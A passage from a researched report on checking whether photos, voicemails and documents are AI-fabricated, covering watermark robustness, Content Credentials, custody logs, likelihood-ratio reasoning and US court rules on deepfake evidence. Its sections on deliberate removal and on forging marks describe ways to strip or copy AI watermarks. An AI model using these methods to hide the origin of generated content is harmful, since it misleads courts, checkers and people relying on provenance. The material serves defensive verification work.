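For video, *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four watermarking methods on clips from three generators and found significant weaknesses against both removal and forgery. Detectors' catch rates collapsed in Liang and colleagues' re-encoding tests, but those tests did not involve watermarks, so they can't show how well a watermark would have survived in the same clips.

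### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to remove an image watermark can add noise to the picture and have a generator clean it up. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) points out that the result is a different picture with the same content, so training a mark to withstand compression and cropping doesn't prepare it for this attack. The attack also improves whenever image generators do.

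Other attacks target the pattern itself. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) scrambled the frequencies in which durable marks have to lie, without access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme. Detection fell to at most 43% even for the marks that held up best, which are built into the structure of a picture.

A forger can remove a text watermark by having a model that doesn't add one rewrite the text. United Nations University describes a 2025 attack that requires less rewriting. It finds the words where the model had the most freedom to choose, which is where the watermark is concentrated, and rewrites only those. This removes most of the watermark without changing the meaning.

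Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can withstand every such attack. Their proof rests on two assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge whether an altered item is still as good as the original, for example by asking another AI model.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from one good version to practically any other.

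The attacker changes the item, keeps the change if the quality holds, and repeats. After enough rounds, the item is close to a random choice from all the good versions that could have answered the same request. Only a few of those versions can count as marked, or the detector would constantly raise false alarms, so the final version is very unlikely to carry the mark. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even a model as capable as the one that made the item.

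How much this matters depends on whether the second assumption holds for the item. It is plausible for an essay, which has a vast number of good versions, but less plausible for a contract clause whose exact wording matters, though a text like that has little room for a watermark anyway. The proof also doesn't show that removal is quick or easy, and a careless forger won't try it. Watermarks are therefore better at catching people who didn't expect a check than people who prepared for one.

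### Marks on genuine items

The easiest way to put a watermark on genuine evidence is to run it through a tool that adds one. A witness who asks Claude to translate her statement gets back marked text, because Claude chose every word of the translation. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the ideas, text or data in a marked item may come from another source. A finding from OpenAI's public checker may likewise show only that a file was exported from OpenAI's tools. A genuine photograph uploaded to improve the lighting could come back with a mark, and anyone who wanted to discredit the photograph could do this on purpose.

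Attackers can also copy a mark onto a real photograph without using the tool. One method estimates the hidden pattern from a collection of marked pictures and adds it to the photograph. Another, called imprinting, adjusts the photograph very slightly until it appears to have been generated from the starting noise of a marked picture.

Making a watermark harder to remove can make it easier to forge, because a mark that survives heavy changes may be easier to copy into another image. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that Stable Signature resisted forgery but was easy to remove, while Gaussian Shading resisted removal but not forgery. The paper's own method verified ownership 99% of the time after removal attacks and 96.3% after forgery attempts. Its developers reported these results and chose the attacks, so other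 attacks may succeed more often.

An attacker can collect a large amount of text from a model and work out which words the watermark favours after which others. In a study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) includes how hard a mark is to learn and forge in its test of a technique's reliability.

### Who can read the marks

A watermark can normally be read only with its owner's key. Although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all use some form of SynthID, one reader doesn't necessarily work for all three. Anthropic says its key can't be used to identify text from another company's model, and OpenAI's public checker only reports marks from OpenAI's own tools.

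| Company | What carries a hidden mark | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Text, images, audio and video | Anyone can check pictures and videos in the Gemini app; access to the fuller detector was limited in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Images since May 2026 and audio since July 2026; text in the EU, and elsewhere if a business customer switches it on | Anyone, for images and audio; approved researchers and expert organisations, for text |
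| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some companies |
| Meta | Images | Meta and partner platforms, as of 2025 |

Text marking has spread quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) looked at seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Google was marking text in its products. OpenAI had a research version at the time, and the institute found none at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

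Companies restrict access to text detectors partly because the tools make errors. OpenAI cited the risk of missed marks and false alarms when it kept its detector off the public web. A public detector would also let a forger keep editing and retesting a text until the mark disappeared. But the restriction means that ordinary checkers, such as a small insurer or a tenant, can't use the tool. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published no false-alarm or miss rates for its text mark, so even a checker with access would have struggled to judge how reliable a result was.

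Watermarking mostly fails with open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run. The program that picks a model's words or saves its pictures usually adds the watermark, and whoever runs the program can edit it to leave the watermark out. Deleting one line of code did this in the original release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Developers can build a watermark into the model itself, but further training may remove it.

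### What a result is worth

Suppose a watermark reader finds a mark in 90% of the fabricated pictures from one generator and in 0.1% of genuine photographs. A mark is 900 times as likely on one of those fabricated pictures as on a genuine photograph. If 1 picture in 100 were a fabrication from this generator, about 90% of the marked pictures would be fabricated. Few of the detectors in the earlier sections could provide evidence this strong.

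If 5% of genuine photographs carried the mark because their owners had retouched them with the same company's tool or someone had forged the mark, the ratio would fall to 18 and only about 15% of the marked pictures would be fabricated. A checker who finds a mark should ask who had the item and whether anyone had a reason to edit it or discredit it. A copy from before that person had the item would help most.

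A missing watermark is only weak evidence that an item is genuine. Suppose a checker thinks an item is as likely to be fabricated as genuine, and that only one forger in ten uses a marked generator and leaves the mark intact. Finding no mark would lower the chance of fabrication from 50% to about 47%. OpenAI's checker therefore draws no firm conclusion when it finds nothing. A missing mark means more when the submitter has said which tool made the item. For example, a long, unedited text that supposedly came straight from a current Claude model should carry a mark, so finding none would cast doubt on that account.

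### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. People who publish deepfakes have to disclose them, and so do those who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

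These duties began on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had longer to add marks. AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026) gave their deadline as the end of the year, while BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* dates the marking duty to 2 December, so the extra time appears to have run out. Items made before these dates may lawfully carry no mark, and most evidence in current disputes probably predates them.

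The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the marking duty. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories, and Information Age, an Australian technology publication, lists Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among them. The code exempts text under 200 tokens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the code's drafting, defended marking by saying that it harms quality only in very short texts. The exemption covers most text messages, receipts and short emails, which the z-test could hardly check even if they were marked.

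California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day in August, after lawmakers postponed it from January. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. According to CEPA, a US think tank, it requires large providers to put origin disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer tools that detect them, but doesn't cover text. People in California can therefore expect a public tool for checking whether an image came from a large provider's generator, but have no right to one for checking a letter.

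Article 50 also covers open-source systems, so their developers must provide a way to mark the output. However, a forger can switch off the marking on a private computer.

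## Tracing where a file came from

A watermark can link an item to a generator, but most genuine photographs and letters have none. A verifier can instead trace a file from the device or program that made it to the person presenting it. Some files carry a signed record of this history. For the rest, the verifier has to reconstruct it from the original file, the people who held it and the logs of the services it passed through.

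### How Content Credentials work

The standard behind Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators can all attach them to a file. The process has four steps:

1. The device or program calculates a hash of the file.
2. It writes a record that contains the hash and a list of statements, for example that a particular camera created the picture on a certain date, or that an AI tool edited it.
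3. It signs the record with a secret key and adds a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches for whoever holds the key.
4. The recipient opens the file in a checking program, which recalculates the hash, tests the signature against the certificate, and looks for the issuing authority on C2PA's trust list.

Web browsers use the same type of certificate to confirm that they have reached the right website.

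If someone later crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record that refers to the old one, so a reader can follow the edits in order. A program that doesn't support the standard may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the file. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask for the original but not proof of deceit. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that newspaper picture editors routinely crop photographs and adjust their exposure, and that these honest edits also alter the hash.

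### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular key signed the record, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. C2PA (2025) says that Content Credentials do not show whether the recorded history is true. Jia and colleagues add that checking the signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

If someone photographs a forged paper receipt with a camera that signs its pictures, the signature will be valid because the camera did photograph the receipt. The same is true of a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

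A signed record can also conflict with other evidence in the same file. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that a picture can have both a valid record attributing it to a human and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Each check passes because neither takes the other into account. A verifier should therefore run both, since a conflict is a good reason to investigate.

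### Which media can carry a record

Image, video, audio, PDF and Office files can carry a hidden record of their origin, but a plain text file contains only its characters. C2PA therefore allows a text file's record to be kept in a separate online store. The reader then has to find it, and the hash stops matching if anyone changes even a comma. Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's summary, reports that version 2.4 of the standard can embed records in unstructured text. This will rarely help with a disputed message, because people don't usually sign their messages.

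Signing is also a poor fit for voicemails, because the phone company's system makes the recording. A signature would show only that the sound came over the phone line, so a cloned voice played into a telephone would be signed just as a real one would.

### Records that disappear on the way

Social media platforms often remove the record. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested this with a video from OpenAI's generator Sora, whose record included the words "Created using Generative AI". All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, but viewers had to click to open the description to see the disclosure, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

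A platform can also read the record and label the post before discarding the record, and this labelling has improved. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* tested five platforms with more than 200 AI-generated images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator's previous audit, in October 2025, found labels on 169 of 516 posts.

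Some of the failures began with the generators. Indicator's audit found that Meta, which helps run C2PA, did not seem to attach Content Credentials to items made on its own AI website. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media*, in which IPTC, a news-industry standards body, describes the audit.

Records can also disappear without any platform's involvement. Indicator found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata, as did cropping it. C2PA does not prevent someone from removing the whole record.

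C2PA's partial remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and link the file to that copy with a watermark. If there is no watermark, software can search the stored records using a fingerprint, which is a summary of how the file looks or sounds. Different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review any match.

A missing record is therefore very weak evidence of fabrication. If 99% of fabricated photographs and 95% of genuine ones reached a verifier without a record, a missing record would be only 1.04 times as likely for a fabricated photograph as for a genuine one. It would be much stronger evidence if the owner claimed that the file was untouched and came from a phone that signs every picture.

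### When a valid signature misleads

In 2025 a Nikon Z6 III signed an AI-generated picture as a genuine photograph. Nikon had added Content Credentials to the camera that August. In early September Adam Horshack, a member of the DPReview photography forum, found that one of the camera's features could be misused to sign pictures the camera had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) shows his AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, which passed the check. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that he did not have to break the camera's cryptography.

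Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel reports that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon later told registered users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Revoking the certificates also casts doubt on the genuine pictures that honest photographers signed with them.

Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but the revocation didn't fully work. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested Horshack's image months later (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns.

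Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses:

- **Dates.** The record can include a timestamp from an outside service, but nothing in the signed data refers to it, so an attacker can replace it without breaking the signature.
- **Locations.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS position outside the protected part of the file so that owners can remove it for privacy. The researchers inserted a false location, and a checking tool displayed it without a warning.
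- **Expiry.** A picture from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

C2PA handles certificate expiry with a trusted timestamp, which proves that the signature was made before the certificate expired. Someone has to remember to add the timestamp while the certificate is still valid.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on Content Credentials yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. That seems right if the record would be the only evidence. It is still useful alongside other evidence, because a forger can't change the protected part of a picture without a key that checking tools accept or a fault like Nikon's. A verifier can run the file through two checking tools, look for security notices from the camera's maker, and confirm the date and place separately.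 They can also save the results the same day in case the record later expires.

### Which devices sign

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to attach Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The technology magazine Stuff reports that Google began building the technology into its phone cameras in 2025, and that Nikon, Sony and Canon have started using it in some of their cameras. Samsung's Galaxy S25 also signs pictures. There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of cameras and phones that sign pictures, but it is probably small because only recent models do so and people keep their devices for years.

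Young and colleagues warn that an ordinary camera working offline can't provide a high-confidence record, and recommend that makers put signing inside secure hardware. Apple took a similar approach, outside the C2PA standard, with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. In a special camera mode, the image sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's software can touch them. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into a viewable Reference Image with as little processing as possible. Apple (2026) argues that if a system signs a picture only after processing it, attackers can feed in false pixel data before it is signed.

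Apple's system also handles dates more carefully. The phone collects a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and another after the photograph. The picture must have been taken between that time and the one before it.

*Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) calls the feature the most reliable method yet of showing what a camera captured. Gregory, who has long campaigned for such features at the human rights organisation WITNESS, adds that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of a screen. Apple also limits the feature to the main camera on two models, and the owner has to switch it on before taking the picture, which few people will have done before an unexpected event such as a car crash.

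### The original file and who held it

Most files have no signed record, so verifiers still depend on older methods. The best starting point is the native file, the version the device first saved. A photograph usually contains Exif metadata, including the date, the camera model and sometimes the location. Young and colleagues note that anyone can easily edit this information because it is unsigned. It is therefore better for catching careless forgers than for proving a picture genuine. For example, the metadata must be wrong if it dates a photograph to March but lists a phone that went on sale that September.

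The device itself often provides better evidence. The verifier can ask to see the pictures taken just before and after the disputed one and check that their file numbers, lighting and location fit with it. Inventing a consistent afternoon of photographs takes much longer than changing the date on one. An honest person may have only a copy from a messaging app, but it deserves attention if the original should exist and the owner can't explain why it's missing. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a draft list of warning signs for US courts that includes missing metadata, a missing native file and gaps in custody.

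The chain of custody starts when someone takes charge of the file. That person logs who supplied it, when and how, calculates its hash, and keeps one copy untouched. Each later recipient signs the log and calculates the hash again. This can reveal changes made after the first entry, but not before it.

Server and account logs can cover the period before a custody log starts. Suppose a tenant gives her lawyer a video in June and says it shows a leak in January. The lawyer's custody log starts in June, but the tenant's cloud backup may hold a copy that the service received on 12 January. If the hashes of the two copies match, nobody made or altered the video after that date. The tenant could still have staged the leak or filmed it earlier.

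The verifier should get such logs directly from the company, because a screenshot of a log is easy to fake. A company with no interest in the dispute has little reason to alter its records, but it may have deleted them or may require a court order before releasing them. Logs also identify only an account, which someone other than its owner may have been using. Ferrara argues that high-stakes decisions require both a detector's score and a history that others can audit, so an organisation that expects disputes should decide in advance which logs to keep.

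### The best outside check for each medium

A file with a fully traced history can still show something misleading, so the verifier should also check its content against outside evidence. The table lists the most useful check for each medium and what that check can miss.

| Medium | Best outside check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The place, the sun's position and the weather on the claimed date | A staged scene, or an edit that leaves the surroundings alone |
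| Video | A second recording by someone unconnected with the first | An event that was staged for both cameras |
| Voice message | The phone company's list of calls from the supposed speaker's number | A real call whose recording someone has replaced |
| Document | The issuer's own record of the date, amount and payee | An issuer who is part of the fraud |
| Written text | The message in the sender's account, or the mail server's logs | Someone else using the sender's account |

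Shadows can help check a photograph's claimed date and place. At noon in London in late December, the sun is only about 15° above the horizon, so a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow about 6.7 metres long on level ground (1.8 ÷ tan 15°). At any other time that day, the shadow is longer. If a photograph said to be taken there that day shows a two-metre shadow, the date or place is wrong, or the picture is fabricated. Weather records can rule out a sunny street on a day of continuous rain. A search for earlier copies online can expose a photograph of a 2019 flood passed off as last night's storm.

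A verifier who has two recordings of one event can compare the time between things that both cameras captured. If a bus passes four seconds after a door slams in one video, it should do so in the other, even if the cameras' clocks disagree. Security systems often record over old footage within weeks, so the verifier has to request it quickly.

The number shown on the recipient's phone is weak evidence of who left a voice message, because callers can fake it. The supposed speaker's phone company can list the calls that really came from that number. It won't have a record of a voice note sent through an app, so the verifier would need to look for the note on the supposed speaker's phone.

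### Combining checks on a disputed voicemail

Suppose an employee plays a voicemail in which her manager seems to approve two extra weeks of paid leave, but the manager denies leaving it. Based on similar disputes, an investigator estimates a 20% chance that the recording is fake, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25).

The investigator first runs a detector that catches 60% of fakes on similar recordings and wrongly flags 20% of genuine ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3. The detector flags the voicemail. The investigator then asks for the list of outgoing calls from the manager's phone and finds no call to the employee at that time. If such a call would be missing for 80% of fakes and 8% of genuine voicemails, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 10.

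Each result multiplies the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a fake | Chance of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| The detector flags the recording | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The call list shows no such call | 10 | 7.5 | 88% |

Based on the flag alone, the recording is more likely genuine than fake, but the call's absence from the call list makes it more likely fake. If the list had shown the call, the likelihood ratio would have been 20% divided by 92%, or about 0.22, and the chance of a fake would have fallen to 14%. With a starting chance of 1 in 100, the flag and the missing call together would raise the chance of a fake to only 23%.

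Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the checks' errors are independent, and here they may not be. If the manager really did leave the voicemail but called through an internet calling app, the phone company would have no record of the call, and the app's compression might also trigger the detector.

To allow for this, the investigator needs the second ratio among recordings that the detector has already flagged:

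likelihood ratio = chance of no call record if the flagged recording is fake ÷ chance of no call record if the flagged recording is genuine

Suppose the detector flags 60% of the genuine voicemails that have no call record, compared with 20% of genuine voicemails overall. Then 24% of flagged genuine voicemails have no call record (8% × 60% ÷ 20%). If the two results are still unrelated for fakes, the ratio is 80% ÷ 24%, or about 3.3. The odds rise to 2.5, so the chance of a fake is 71% instead of 88%.

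A second detector can cause the same problem. So can a second multimodal model, because Tan and colleagues found that these models tend to make the same mistakes. Two documents copied from one phone bill count as a single check. Before multiplying, the investigator should look for one innocent explanation that would produce both results and test it, in this case by checking the manager's work phone for calling apps and their call histories. If the phone has no such app and the manager had no chance to remove one, the chance of a fake is higher than 71%.

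## Deciding in court whether evidence is genuine

The investigator with the disputed voicemail could estimate a 71% chance that it was fake and keep looking, but a court has to reach a decision on the evidence the two sides bring. The judge decides what the jury may see and hear, and the jury decides what to believe. In US federal courts, this division of work follows rules of evidence that date from 1975, when almost no one could make a convincing fake video.

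### The low bar of Rule 901

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item has to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, not whether it is. One witness is often enough, such as the person who took a photograph or someone who recognises a voice. Newspapers and sealed public records don't need a witness, because Rule 902 treats them as self-authenticating.

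For most other questions about whether evidence is admissible, the judge applies a higher standard and must find that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. Suppose a woman testifies that a recorded threat is in her brother's voice, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the recording is genuine. Under Rule 901 the jury would hear it because a reasonable juror could believe her, but under the higher standard the judge would exclude it.

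In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia, one side in a settlement dispute produced a recording of a phone call, and the other said the voice was a deepfake. After a hearing, the court accepted the recording because a person who knew the defendant's voice identified it. That satisfies Rule 901, but it is weak evidence that the voice wasn't cloned. Listeners in the cloning experiments accepted clones nearly as often as genuine recordings, although someone who knows the speaker may do better.

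### Fakes offered as genuine, and genuine evidence called fake

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos of a witness that turned out to be AI-generated. Law professor Daniel Capra describes the case in a 2026 memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules. As the committee's reporter, he drafts its proposals.

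Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared the videos with an authentic one of the same witness. In the disputed videos, the accent, pauses and gestures were different, the speech was monotone, and the mouth didn't match the words. One video's metadata listed an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' account required a feature found only on much newer phones. She dismissed the whole case as a punishment.

The case is only modest evidence that courts can catch fakes. Capra calls the deepfake one of the worst ever, and the judge had a genuine video of the same person to compare it with, which most courts don't have. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

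The opposite risk is that a court discards genuine evidence because someone calls it fake. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), a woman received a video that showed a man sexually abusing her as she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the recording. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The defendant's lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court held that the woman's detailed testimony was enough to authenticate it.

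New York's highest court reached the opposite result in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family court case about videos that appeared to show the sexual abuse of a child. It ruled 4–3 that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The majority gave little weight to the furniture matching the real room, because forgers usually start from real pictures and alter only what they need to. It also noted that someone who had held the videos had technical skills.

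The majority was right about the technology, since a generator can build a convincing clip from a single genuine frame. A room in a clip that matches the real one therefore shows little more than that the maker had pictures of the room. The woman's testimony in *Amyda* was stronger evidence because a forger would have needed pictures of her bedroom, her body and the defendant's hand, which few people could have had.

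The New York dissenters worried that if matching details no longer count and a bare suspicion is enough, anyone facing a video can call it a deepfake, and the other side has to prove it isn't. Erica Yew, a California judge, also worries that deepfakes could shift the burden of proof without anyone having thought through whether they should.

Answering an unsupported claim can also be expensive. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a scuffle with casino security said that someone had added words he never spoke to the footage. His evidence was a jolt in the picture lasting about two and a half seconds. The police department's systems administrator swore that its staff could not add anything to the footage, the casino's owner paid for a forensic report on the original files, and the judge watched the recordings before rejecting the claim. A tenant with one video on an old phone often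 can't afford the kind of response that a large organisation can.

Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the council's guidelines create no new law and don't bind courts. They advise judges to decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, and not to accept it merely because the technology exists or dismiss it outright. One of the guidelines' examples is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

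A court doesn't have to decide whether a video is genuine if everyone knows it is synthetic. In *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona homicide case, the victim's family played an openly labelled AI video at the sentencing, in which a likeness of the dead man spoke. An Arizona court overturned the sentence in 2026. The question there was whether a court should hear such a video at all.

### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

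The advisory committee has been working on deepfakes since 2023. Its draft Rule 901(c) applies when a party claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of an item, and it works in two steps:

1. The challenger has to present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. Without it, the judge doesn't look into the claim.
2. If the challenger does so, the judge admits the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

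The first step uses the same low standard that Rule 901 now sets for the proponent. Both sides can often meet it, because a reasonable jury could find the item genuine or fake. Such an item goes to the jury under the present rule, but under the draft the judge would first have to be persuaded that it is genuine.

The challenger would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court excuses it, so the other side can prepare a reply. Timing matters because these disputes often need experts. In a 2023 New York case, the court never decided whether recordings had been manipulated because the challenger's expert report arrived late.

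According to the committee's draft explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would ordinarily not be enough at the second step. The witness may believe the item is genuine and still be wrong, because a good fake deceives people who know the speaker or the place. If the defendant had got past the first step, the Burnley recording would therefore have needed more than such testimony.

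In September, Capra proposed adding a list of eight facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa gives the full list, which appears below with an innocent explanation for each fact.

| Fact that could support a challenge | How it can arise honestly |
|---|---|
| Missing or odd metadata | A messaging app stripped it |
| Inconsistent timestamps | A wrong clock or time zone |
| Unexplained edits or compression artefacts | Someone cropped the file, or a platform re-encoded it |
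| A copy offered without the native file | The owner replaced the phone |
| Gaps in the chain of custody that left room for tampering | Families don't keep custody logs |
| Audio faults, or sound out of step with the picture | A poor connection |
| The proponent is known to use generative AI tools | So do many honest people |
| Independent evidence contradicts the item | The other evidence is mistaken |

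Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight describe anything a person could see or hear in the item. The rest concern the file's history or the circumstances around it.

The eight facts are unranked and differ greatly in strength. Courts don't put numbers on these standards, so the following calculation is only a rough illustration. Suppose a judge thinks that 1 disputed item in 10 is fabricated. For the judge to find fabrication more likely than not, the challenger's evidence would have to be more than 9 times as likely to turn up with a fabricated item as with a genuine one. Missing metadata is nearly as common in genuine files as in fabricated ones, so it would hardly change the judge's estimate. A phone company's call list that lacks a call it should show might be enough by itself.

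Most detectors would also fall short. The strongest commercial service for photographs had a likelihood ratio of only about 7. The leading voice detectors could meet the standard on clean recordings, but even the best one misses most short edits.

A second proposal, Rule 707, would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to an AI system's output, such as a deepfake detector's score, when a party offers it without an expert witness.

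### Fifteen judges and one indictment

To find out whether courts need the draft rule, the committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, to survey judges in January 2026. The Center invited all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and those of two specialised courts. Of these, 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and ten of those 15 had seen it once.

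Judges' answers suggest that they are inconsistent in how they handle challenges to whether evidence is genuine. Of those who described how they had dealt with a challenge, 8 had required the challenger to make some initial showing and 9 had not. Of the judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% said they would require an initial showing. Of the 679 who gave details, 42% would want at least some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3% would insist on an expert.

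Five of the 15 judges who had dealt with a challenge wanted a new rule, compared with 55% of those who had not. This may mean that the existing rules worked well enough, although 15 answers are too few to show that the two groups differ.

The survey could count only the fakes that somebody questioned. One judge described a Texas case in which an innocent person was indicted because an informant had given the government false recordings. The government later dropped the charges without explanation, and the court file contains no ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. The facts emerged in open court in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*. Brinsa notes that nobody has established whether generative AI produced the recordings.

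The draft rule wouldn't have stopped that indictment, because the federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply before a grand jury. A grand jury hears from prosecutors, with no opposing lawyer to raise a challenge. An outside check by the investigators before they relied on the informant could have stopped it.

The survey also left out state courts, where most family cases go. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who calls those cases a hotbed for fabricated images. The survey covered only photographs, video and audio, not forged invoices, payslips or message screenshots, though Judge Yew worries about doctored deeds and fabricated phone messages. The figure of 15 therefore does not cover the types of evidence that are easiest to forge.

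### The Boston panel and the state of the draft

In the May *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the committee's chair, explained that the committee did not think an amendment was warranted for now. Few courts had faced the problem, and the survey results were consistent with this. The committee decided to keep the wording ready so it could act quickly, and to consult technical experts in the autumn.

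At a meeting with the committee in Boston on 15 October, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she doesn't expect any scientific method to be able to detect them in future. She added that no universal check exists because each company runs its own watermarking system. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media.

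Both warnings deserve attention because they come from companies that make generators, but they slightly overstate the evidence. People in Tan's test did better than chance on everyday photographs, and some detectors still catch most fabricated pictures. Anderson was also making a prediction, and as Brinsa points out, both speakers work on the labelling systems that would matter more if detection failed. Their main point still holds, because a judge ruling on one exhibit can't rely on an inspection that is right two times out of three.

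As of December 2026, Rule 901(c) is still a working draft that the committee has not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the AI rules, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Before the Boston meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defence lawyers, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the rules were necessary. The parent committee meets next on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

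Delay matters because the process is slow and generators change every few months. Capra calculated that a draft released for public comment in May 2026 could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest. He had suggested releasing the draft, since the committee could withdraw it if the courts saw few deepfakes during the comment period.

Ontario is moving faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported in early November that the province's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text that month.

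### Whether the old methods will cope

Edward Cheng, a law professor, makes the best case for leaving the rules alone. He argues that people have trusted photographs and recordings because they were hard to fake. If anyone can now fake them, jurors will learn this and trust such evidence less. A video will then be about as credible as the testimony of the person who presents it, which courts already know how to test.

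Cheng adds that jurors often make comparable mistakes. They trust eyewitnesses too much and believe they can spot liars by their manner, yet the law generally has no special rules of evidence for either problem. Courts rely on cross-examination, expert witnesses and, occasionally, a warning from the judge. Cheng therefore sees no reason to treat deepfakes differently.

Lawyers already ask who wrote a typed letter, who received it and what else supports it, because its appearance doesn't show that it is genuine. Cheng argues that courts will come to treat video the same way, and that the law won't need to change for this to happen.

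Capra objects that jurors may be fooled for years before their expectations adjust. He also argues that a general level of trust applies equally to a real video and a fake one. A juror who has learned that a third of such videos are fake still doesn't know whether this one is. Cheng's approach also disadvantages genuine recordings with no known source. Nobody could say who filmed the video in *Amyda*, so there was no presenter's word to test, and the video's value depended entirely on how well it matched other evidence.

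The opposing argument is that the rules overestimate people's ability to detect fabrication. They assume that whoever decides authenticity can tell real evidence from synthetic, or at least knows when they can't. The experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier contradicts both assumptions. Cross-examination helps only if someone knows what to ask, and a sincere witness who has been fooled by a voice clone will answer every question honestly and still mislead the jury.

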